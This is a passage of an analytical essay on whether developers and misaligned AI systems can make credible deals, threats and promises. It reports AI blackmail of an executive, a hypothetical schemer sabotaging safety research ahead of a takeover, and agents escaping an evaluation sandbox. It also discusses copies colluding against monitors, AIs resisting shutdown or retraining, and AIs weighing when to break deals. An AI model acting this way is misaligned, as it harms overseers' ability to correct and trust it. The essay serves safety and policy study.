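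The experiment shows that models will make such a threat, but not whether the executive should believe it. Someone who carries out a threat usually loses something by doing so, but this hardly applies to a system that is about to disappear. The system would have little reason to hold back after a refusal, but it would also have little to gain by going ahead. If exposure might make the executive lose his authority and so prevent the replacement, the system would want to send the evidence anyway, and its message would be closer to a warning.

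The system's ability to carry out the threat is more doubtful. The executive, or a colleague he confides in, may be able to cut off its access before it sends anything. If the chance of this is 70 per cent, *p* is at most 0.3. With the stakes of the worked example, that is too low to make him yield, even if he is certain that the system would keep quiet in return for his help. The system could strengthen its threat by arranging for the message to go out automatically unless it intervened, but it would have to convince him that it had done so.

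The system's promise to keep quiet is even weaker. If the executive cancels the replacement, the system still knows about the affair and has access to his company's email. It can use the same secret the next time someone wants to replace it or change its goals, and it has already shown that it will. A human blackmailer usually remains a danger whether or not the victim pays, but the system remains a danger mainly if the executive gives in, because shutting it down quickly, with no copies left running, ends the threat.

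## Deals between people and AI systems

The model that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's experiment had nothing to gain by accepting its replacement. Some AI safety researchers propose paying a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, to reveal its aims or to do honest work despite them. Each side would have to believe that the other will keep its part of the deal.

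### What an early system could sell

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) explains the proposal through a story set in 2028, in which an AI company hands nearly all its software engineering to a system called CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q is a schemer, an AI system that hides its misaligned aims and works against its developers when it thinks it can get away with it. It would like to take over but knows it is too weak. It mostly does its job, but it occasionally sabotages safety research whose quality is hard to judge, and nobody notices. Nine months later the company deploys CoCo-R, a stronger system that is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. If the company had bought a confession from CoCo-Q, it could have been more careful with CoCo-R.

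Redwood Research calls a misaligned system "early" if it has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system has poor alternatives to a deal. Without one, it would need a successor to take control and then do something for it. The successor may well have different aims, especially if the company has changed its training data, and the early system can't bargain with a successor that doesn't exist yet. CoCo-Q could secretly try to train its successor, CoCo-R, to share its aims, but CoCo-Q's own developers failed to give it the aims they wanted even though they didn't have to work in secret.

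In a deal, a system in this position could offer to demonstrate that it can reason without leaving a visible trace, point out security holes, or explain the signals that copies of a model use to cover for one another when one is set to monitor another. It could also promise to stop sabotaging research, or not to attempt a takeover. A developer can test a reported security hole straight away, but might need years to find out whether the sabotage has stopped.

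According to *Dealmaking (AI)*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, proposals for deals usually assume that the AI cannot simply win, finds people credible, expects them to notice cheating and has aims that take few resources to satisfy. Such aims make a deal easier but are not essential. Suppose that an early system wants as large a share of the future's resources as it can get. Without a deal, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything, a later AI has a 30 per cent chance, and people have a 69 per cent chance of keeping control. With the early system's help, people could cut the later AI's chance to 20 per cent and raise their own to 80. If they promise the early system 2 per cent of the future's resources in return, its expected share rises from 1 per cent to 1.6, and theirs rises from 69 per cent to 78.4.

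Alexa Pan, who studies deals between people and AI systems at Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as though it can make deals. In that sense, a system "wants" a payment if the prospect of getting it changes what the system does, whether or not the system has feelings.

### The price of distrust

Suppose that defiance is worth 5 to the system because of what it can gain by continuing to hide its aims. If the system thinks the developer will keep its promise with probability *c*, an offer of *X* is worth *cX* to it, so *X* must exceed 5/*c* to beat defiance. The offer must exceed 10 if the system puts that probability at 50%, and 50 if it puts it at 10%.

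Raising the offer works only up to a point. If the system's cooperation is worth 40 to the developer, and a payment costs the developer as much as it is worth to the system, no deal is possible once *c* falls below one eighth. Larger promises are also more tempting to break. A developer that values its reputation for paying AI systems at 30 has no reason to pay 50, and a system that knows this will ignore an offer of 50. Redwood Research warns that implausibly high offers might reduce credibility.

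Distrust can cancel most of the gain from a deal, even when the gain is very large. In the example of the shared future, a system that believes the promise with probability 0.1 would want at least 12.5 per cent of everything. People could then expect to keep 70 per cent, hardly more than without a deal. No AI company has the authority to give away that much of the future, most of which belongs to people who have not agreed to the deal or are not yet born.

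Redwood Research compares the obstacles to deals between people and AI systems with Fearon's three explanations of why states fight when both would do better to settle: hidden information, stakes that cannot be divided, and promises that one side cannot bind itself to keep. It considers the main bottleneck to be people's difficulty in binding themselves, but is tentatively optimistic that this can be overcome.

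### Why a system may doubt people

Almost everything a model knows comes from data its developers selected. They can also alter its record of a conversation, or train it on invented documents until it believes them. Developers routinely deceive models to test their behavior. Anthropic, for example, made up the company, the executive and the affair in its blackmail experiment. A model offered payment for a confession may reasonably suspect that the offer is another experiment, and that it will confess and get nothing.

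In *Strategy-Stealing Argument Against AI Dealmaking* (2025), Cleo Nardo sets out an argument that this suspicion is unavoidable, because for any honest way of dealing with an AI there is a deceptive way that would get the same cooperation while giving up less. A system that understands this should expect deception. The strength of the argument depends on how well the system can tell honest offers from deceptive ones. If a developer makes four fake offers for every real one, and they all look alike, *c* is 0.2 and a real offer must exceed 25. If the system can recognise the fakes by some flaw, they don't affect how large a real offer must be. So the developer needs a kind of evidence that is harder to fake than to supply honestly.

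A system that does AI research might be able to judge such evidence. To do its research well, it needs accurate knowledge of the field, including how reliably researchers can implant a false belief in a model and how much effort this takes. It could then work out whether deceiving it about a deal would be harder for the developer than honouring it. However, the developer could also have tampered with the system's knowledge of these techniques. Every improvement in techniques for deceiving models also makes honest offers harder to believe, and safety researchers are unlikely to give those techniques up, because they need them for testing.

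Negotiating is itself risky for the AI system. *Agenda*, an essay on trading with partly misaligned AIs, asks how such a system could reveal itself without being shut down at once, or disclose its plans without people using the information against it. The developer also remembers the conversation, which the model forgets by default. If only misaligned models have a reason to ask about the terms, then asking reveals that a model is misaligned, and the developer learns this without giving anything in return. One remedy is to instruct every model to negotiate as though it were misaligned. Aligned models will then ask the same questions, so the developer can't learn whether a model is misaligned until it accepts a deal.

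A sincere developer may also be unable to keep its promise. Much of the payment would come due years later, when the company may have new managers, new owners or a government telling it what to do. The people in charge by then will already have the confession and may see no reason to pay for it.

### Honesty policies

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, has proposed three rules that a company could adopt in advance. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), he accepts that developers will keep telling models some falsehoods, such as wrong instructions for making weapons, misleading details about security, and staged opportunities to misbehave. A model can know this and still believe an offer of a deal, because those situations are so different from an offer. Experiments that put models in all kinds of invented situations are a bigger problem, because one of those situations might be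 an invented offer.

Finnveden's first rule is never to deceive a model about deals. A company would list the situations in which it might want a model's trust, such as paying it to stop hiding its abilities, and would never stage fake versions of them. Finnveden concedes that the boundary between these situations and others is vague. The rule also can't bind the company's customers, who can promise a model anything. The company can only train the model to know that the person it is talking to may be lying.

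Finnveden's other idea for honest communication is for the company to choose a particular string of characters, promise never to lie to a model in a conversation that contains it, and block everyone else from using it. Researchers could still deceive models when the string is absent. But the model relies on the company to learn which string is the real one. Only the holder of a private key could produce a cryptographic signature, but Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside tools, and whoever controls the tools could falsify the result.

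Finally, a company could promise to compensate any model that helps it against the model's own interests, above all a model that it deceived. A system that believed this could treat every offer as real, because the company would later compensate it if the offer turned out to be an experiment. The company would have to work out what the model had wanted and keep the data needed to reconstruct what happened. Finnveden expects that future AI systems will be able to investigate the past in great detail. The promise's credibility therefore depends on how likely it is that people will still be in control by then and will want to investigate.

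Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) applies these ideas in a sample policy for an imaginary company. Statements between a pair of "honesty tags" must be true. Only designated administrators may use the tags, the company logs each use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report every quarter. The policy protects employees who expose violations from retaliation. It also bars the company from removing evidence of its own violations from the training data for new models. A model could learn from outside discussion whether the company has kept to its policy, much as Myerson's independent observers let an adversary judge whether a state has kept its word.

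The draft allows two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, because the model needs to see what people have really written about the tags. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements if those models have to withstand every possible input and it has trained them not to trust the tags. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a model that receives a tagged offer has to decide whether it is one of the models for which the tags don't guarantee truth.

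Forethought's draft policy states an intention to compensate AI systems but expressly makes no firm commitment, because nobody has worked out the details. It does commit the company to keeping the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every model it deploys, so that it could compensate the model later. The draft also leaves open which parts of the policy the company could change and how. Until a company settles that, a system has little reason to rely on the policy for a payment due in ten years.

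### Giving someone the right to sue

People who distrust each other usually sign a contract, but an AI is not a legal person and cannot go to court to enforce one. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of AI systems that have made deals. The developer would donate the payment to the foundation, earmarked for a particular system. The trustees would spend some of it as the system wishes, if this is harmless, and keep most of it in escrow until people can judge whether the system kept its side of the deal. The money might pay for computing power, go to a cause the system favours or stay invested. The system would then have to rely more on the trustees than on the developer, which helps if the developer has chosen people who care about the task. Much would depend on the trustees' character, because the law is not designed to hold them to such a duty.

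Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a scheme that relies on legal rights that courts already enforce. The company owes its obligations to named people the AI trusts, who can sue if the company doesn't meet them. The AI has to believe that these people will keep their promises to it and that courts will uphold their contracts, but not that a court would side with an AI against a company.

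This scheme has the same weakness as Schelling's bet with a third party. The company can pay the people who hold the contract to cancel it, and the AI cannot object because it is not a party to it. The company can reduce this risk by choosing people who would refuse the money, or by dividing the right to sue among too many people to buy out easily. A lawsuit can also take years, and winning it may be worthless if AI systems transform the economy or bring down a government in the meantime.

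Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue in their own names, as corporations do. They expect peace to come from trade, in which people might, for instance, supply computing power in return for a cure for a disease. They do not think people and AIs could simply sign a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it, and a deal on that scale would be beyond any ordinary court to enforce.

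Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, people and advanced AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company has good reason to switch off or reprogram a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals if it can have one that shares 80 per cent. The system foresees this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first. The payoffs from the first round of Myerson's game can illustrate the dilemma. Each side gets 30 if both hold back and 20 if both attack, but if only one attacks, the attacker gets 50 and the victim gets 0.

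A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem. If it moves value *x* from people to the AI, the AI gets 30 + *x* from peace and people get 30 − *x*. The AI prefers peace to attacking a peaceful opponent only if *x* is at least 20. People would then get at most 10 from peace but 50 from attacking. But trade adds to both sides' payoffs. If it is worth more than 20 to each, neither gains by attacking an opponent that holds back.

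But if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still better, because it yields 20 and holding back yields 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, and each side still needs some reassurance about the other. Trade also protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many suppose, because people can have a comparative advantage in some work even when AIs are better at all of it. An AI whose time is extremely valuable gains by leaving less valuable tasks to people. Even so, an AI that grows stronger might come to value what it could seize more than what it could buy, and no contract written now would be enforceable then. Rising states have the same problem when they promise not to demand more later.

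### Paying at once

A developer can avoid most of these problems by paying immediately, in a form that it cannot take back. Money in an account is not enough, because the developer could empty the account or a court could rule that the AI never owned the money. A donation that a charity has already received is safer, and so is computing time that the system uses at once. The system then doesn't have to trust the developer's successors or a future court, although it still has to know that the payment is real.

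Researchers have kept at least one promise of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters about its objections. Some versions of the offer included a donation to causes of the model's choice. Transformer reports that the model accepted a deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and that the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. Offering money had no more effect than offering to bring the model's objections directly to Fish. The model may have cared more about a hearing than about the donation, or it may have responded mainly to being asked politely.

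The donation adds only a little to people's record of paying, because a developer that meant to break its word later, over something worth billions, would also have paid $4,000 to look trustworthy. A reader commenting on Nardo's argument points out that a long record may not be worth much if the relationship is likely to end soon after the stakes become large. The early steps of a gradual exchange fail for the same reason if both sides can foresee the last step.

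Small, quick rewards suit systems with modest or short-term aims. A system that wants lasting influence over the future will not reveal its secrets in exchange for an afternoon of computing time. Giving it something that brings lasting influence, such as money it can invest freely or permission to run copies of itself, could help it take over.

### Why people may doubt the system

A developer who makes a deal with a model is talking to one copy of it in one conversation. The next copy will not remember the deal and might not feel bound by it. Redwood Research suggests having the model write a summary of the agreement for developers to place in later prompts, or training it on documents about the negotiation. But further training may also change the model's aims, which would make its earlier agreement weak evidence of what it will do. Some models may also be unable to keep a deal but accept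 one anyway, perhaps because they picked up the idea from articles about dealmaking.

An AI today has no property to lose if it breaks a deal, as a human debtor does, but delaying its payment gives it something to lose. Suppose the developer promises to pay *D* if future investigators examine the system's work and find no cheating. They would detect cheating with probability *g*, and the system assigns probability *c* to being paid if it doesn't cheat. Cheating gains the system 5 but reduces its expected payment by *gcD*, so it keeps its word only if *gcD* is greater than 5. If *g* and *c* are both one half, *D* has to be more than 20. If *g* stays at one half but *c* is one tenth, *D* has to be more than 100.

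Paying in advance gives the system no reason to keep its promise, since it keeps the money whether or not it cheats. Immediate payment therefore works best for things the system can hand over all at once, such as proof of a security hole. If the system promises to work honestly for a year, people need to hold back at least part of the payment, and the system has to trust them to pay it later.

The system may also be unable to prove that it is misaligned. An admission alone will not convince sceptics, who can say that the model is repeating a story from its training data. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* recommends paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, but it is difficult to settle what counts as compelling. Showing that it can hide its reasoning would be weak evidence, because an aligned model might be able to do the same. Pointing to sabotage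 in work it did months ago, before anybody offered it money, would be much better evidence.

Honest alignment research is harder to buy than evidence because people have trouble judging it. They pay the system because it could do the work badly without anyone noticing. People can test some examples and use them to improve their monitoring, and a system that isn't sure what they can detect may work honestly rather than risk its payment. But a system that knows enough to judge whether an offer is real probably also knows which of its mistakes people can find.

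As an AI system becomes stronger, it may gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Suppose it is owed 50 and believes it has a one-half chance of being paid, so the deal is worth 25 to it on average. If a successful takeover would bring it 100 and a failed one nothing, it should keep the deal until its chance of success passes 25 per cent. Redwood Research hopes that a promised payment will give the system a stake in a future that people control, and this example supports that hope as long as the system stays weak. A developer might therefore use the system briefly, train another on the honest work it has paid for, and retire the first. The system would ask for a larger payment in return, because it would know that it was helping to make itself obsolete.

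### Whether shutdown is a deterrent

Developers could threaten a misaligned system instead of paying it, most obviously with shutdown or retraining. But such threats may not work as deterrence does between states. An AI has no cities, people or industry for an enemy to threaten, and it cannot lose office for backing down, as a leader can. Someone may also be able to copy its weights to another server in moments, in which case switching off one copy would do it little harm. And deterrence works only on an agent that considers the punishment before acting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether they considered what might happen to them afterwards.

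Salib and Goldstein point out that shutting down or reprogramming an AI system would stop it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. A system with long-term aims therefore has a reason to avoid both, even if it has no survival instinct. This argument doesn't apply to a short-lived agent that cares only about its current task, or to a system that expects another copy to finish the work.

The more serious difficulty is that shutdown hardly depends on whether the system complies. Salib and Goldstein argue that sanctions would add little deterrence because a misaligned system already expects people to switch it off. In the terms used earlier, *p* and *r* are both high. Suppose the system gains 5 from defiance and loses 20 from shutdown. The threat then works only if *p* − *r* is more than 0.25. If a better model is ready, the developer might shut the system down 95 per cent of the time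 after defiance and 90 per cent after compliance. The difference is only 0.05, so the system defies.

A company's warning that it will replace an inferior or disobedient model is easy to believe, because doing so is in the company's interest. Schelling would call this a warning rather than a threat. It is harder for the company to promise believably that it will *not* replace a model that behaves well. If such a promise cut *r*, the chance that a well-behaved model is replaced, to 50 per cent, the difference between *p*, the chance for a misbehaving model, and *r* would be 0.45, and the system would comply. For a system that minds deletion more than idleness, keeping the weights of retired models might serve as part of that promise. However, Forethought's draft would keep every deployed model's weights, including those of models that had misbehaved, so for such a system *p* would fall along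 with *r*.

Rulers who fear a coup still need a strong army, so they watch it, divide its command and promote loyal officers, which makes it somewhat less effective. An officer's obedience depends partly on whether he thinks he would be caught and punished. Developers who monitor AI systems and restrict their access also rely on detection and punishment. This suggests that threats can have some effect without a nuclear arsenal behind them, but only while the monitoring works and the system has something to lose.

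### Objections to paying

Some critics doubt that present models have aims stable enough to bargain with, since a model may seem to want different things under different prompts. Researchers disagree about how coherent models' goals are, according to Transformer, which asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal. The model replied that it could not tell whether its answer reflected anything real. Stable aims matter most for a promise that many copies have to keep over a long period. A developer who pays for one piece of evidence in one conversation can check it and doesn't need the model's aims to stay the same afterward.

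Payment could also encourage the behaviour developers want to prevent. Redwood Research suggests making payment depend on whether a model really was scheming and really can help. This avoids paying models that only claim to be schemers, but a model with nothing to confess would earn nothing. Transformer describes how a standing offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own past scheming might lead a model to conclude that it should scheme, avoid getting caught and keep the evidence. Anthropic partly blames some of its models' misbehaviour on science fiction in their training data, so an offer published on the internet might also influence later models trained on it.

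A developer could reduce this incentive by paying only for conduct that predates the offer, but later models will have read about the earlier payments. It could also reward models for proving that they have nothing to hide, although nobody yet knows how a model would prove that. Paying a system to refrain from a takeover is riskier than paying it for information, because it rewards the system for being dangerous, and the system could ask for payment again as it grew more capable.

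Peter Salib, who favours giving AIs the right to contract, doubts that confessing would be a good bargain for the system. He told Transformer that if a model exposes itself, its developers may alter it or keep it out of use, and it would then lose its part in a cooperative future. The payment would have to make up for that loss, which could be far larger than the 5 in the example.

Some misaligned systems might want very little, such as a few hours of computing time each week to draw fractals. If there is some chance that such a model can suffer, withholding the time until it confesses might be wrong. Finnveden considers moral decency a point in favour of an honesty policy, and told the publication Transformer that nice things that are easy and plausibly helpful seem worth doing. A developer that gives the model computing time unconditionally can no longer offer it in exchange for a confession,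 and would have to find something else the model wants.
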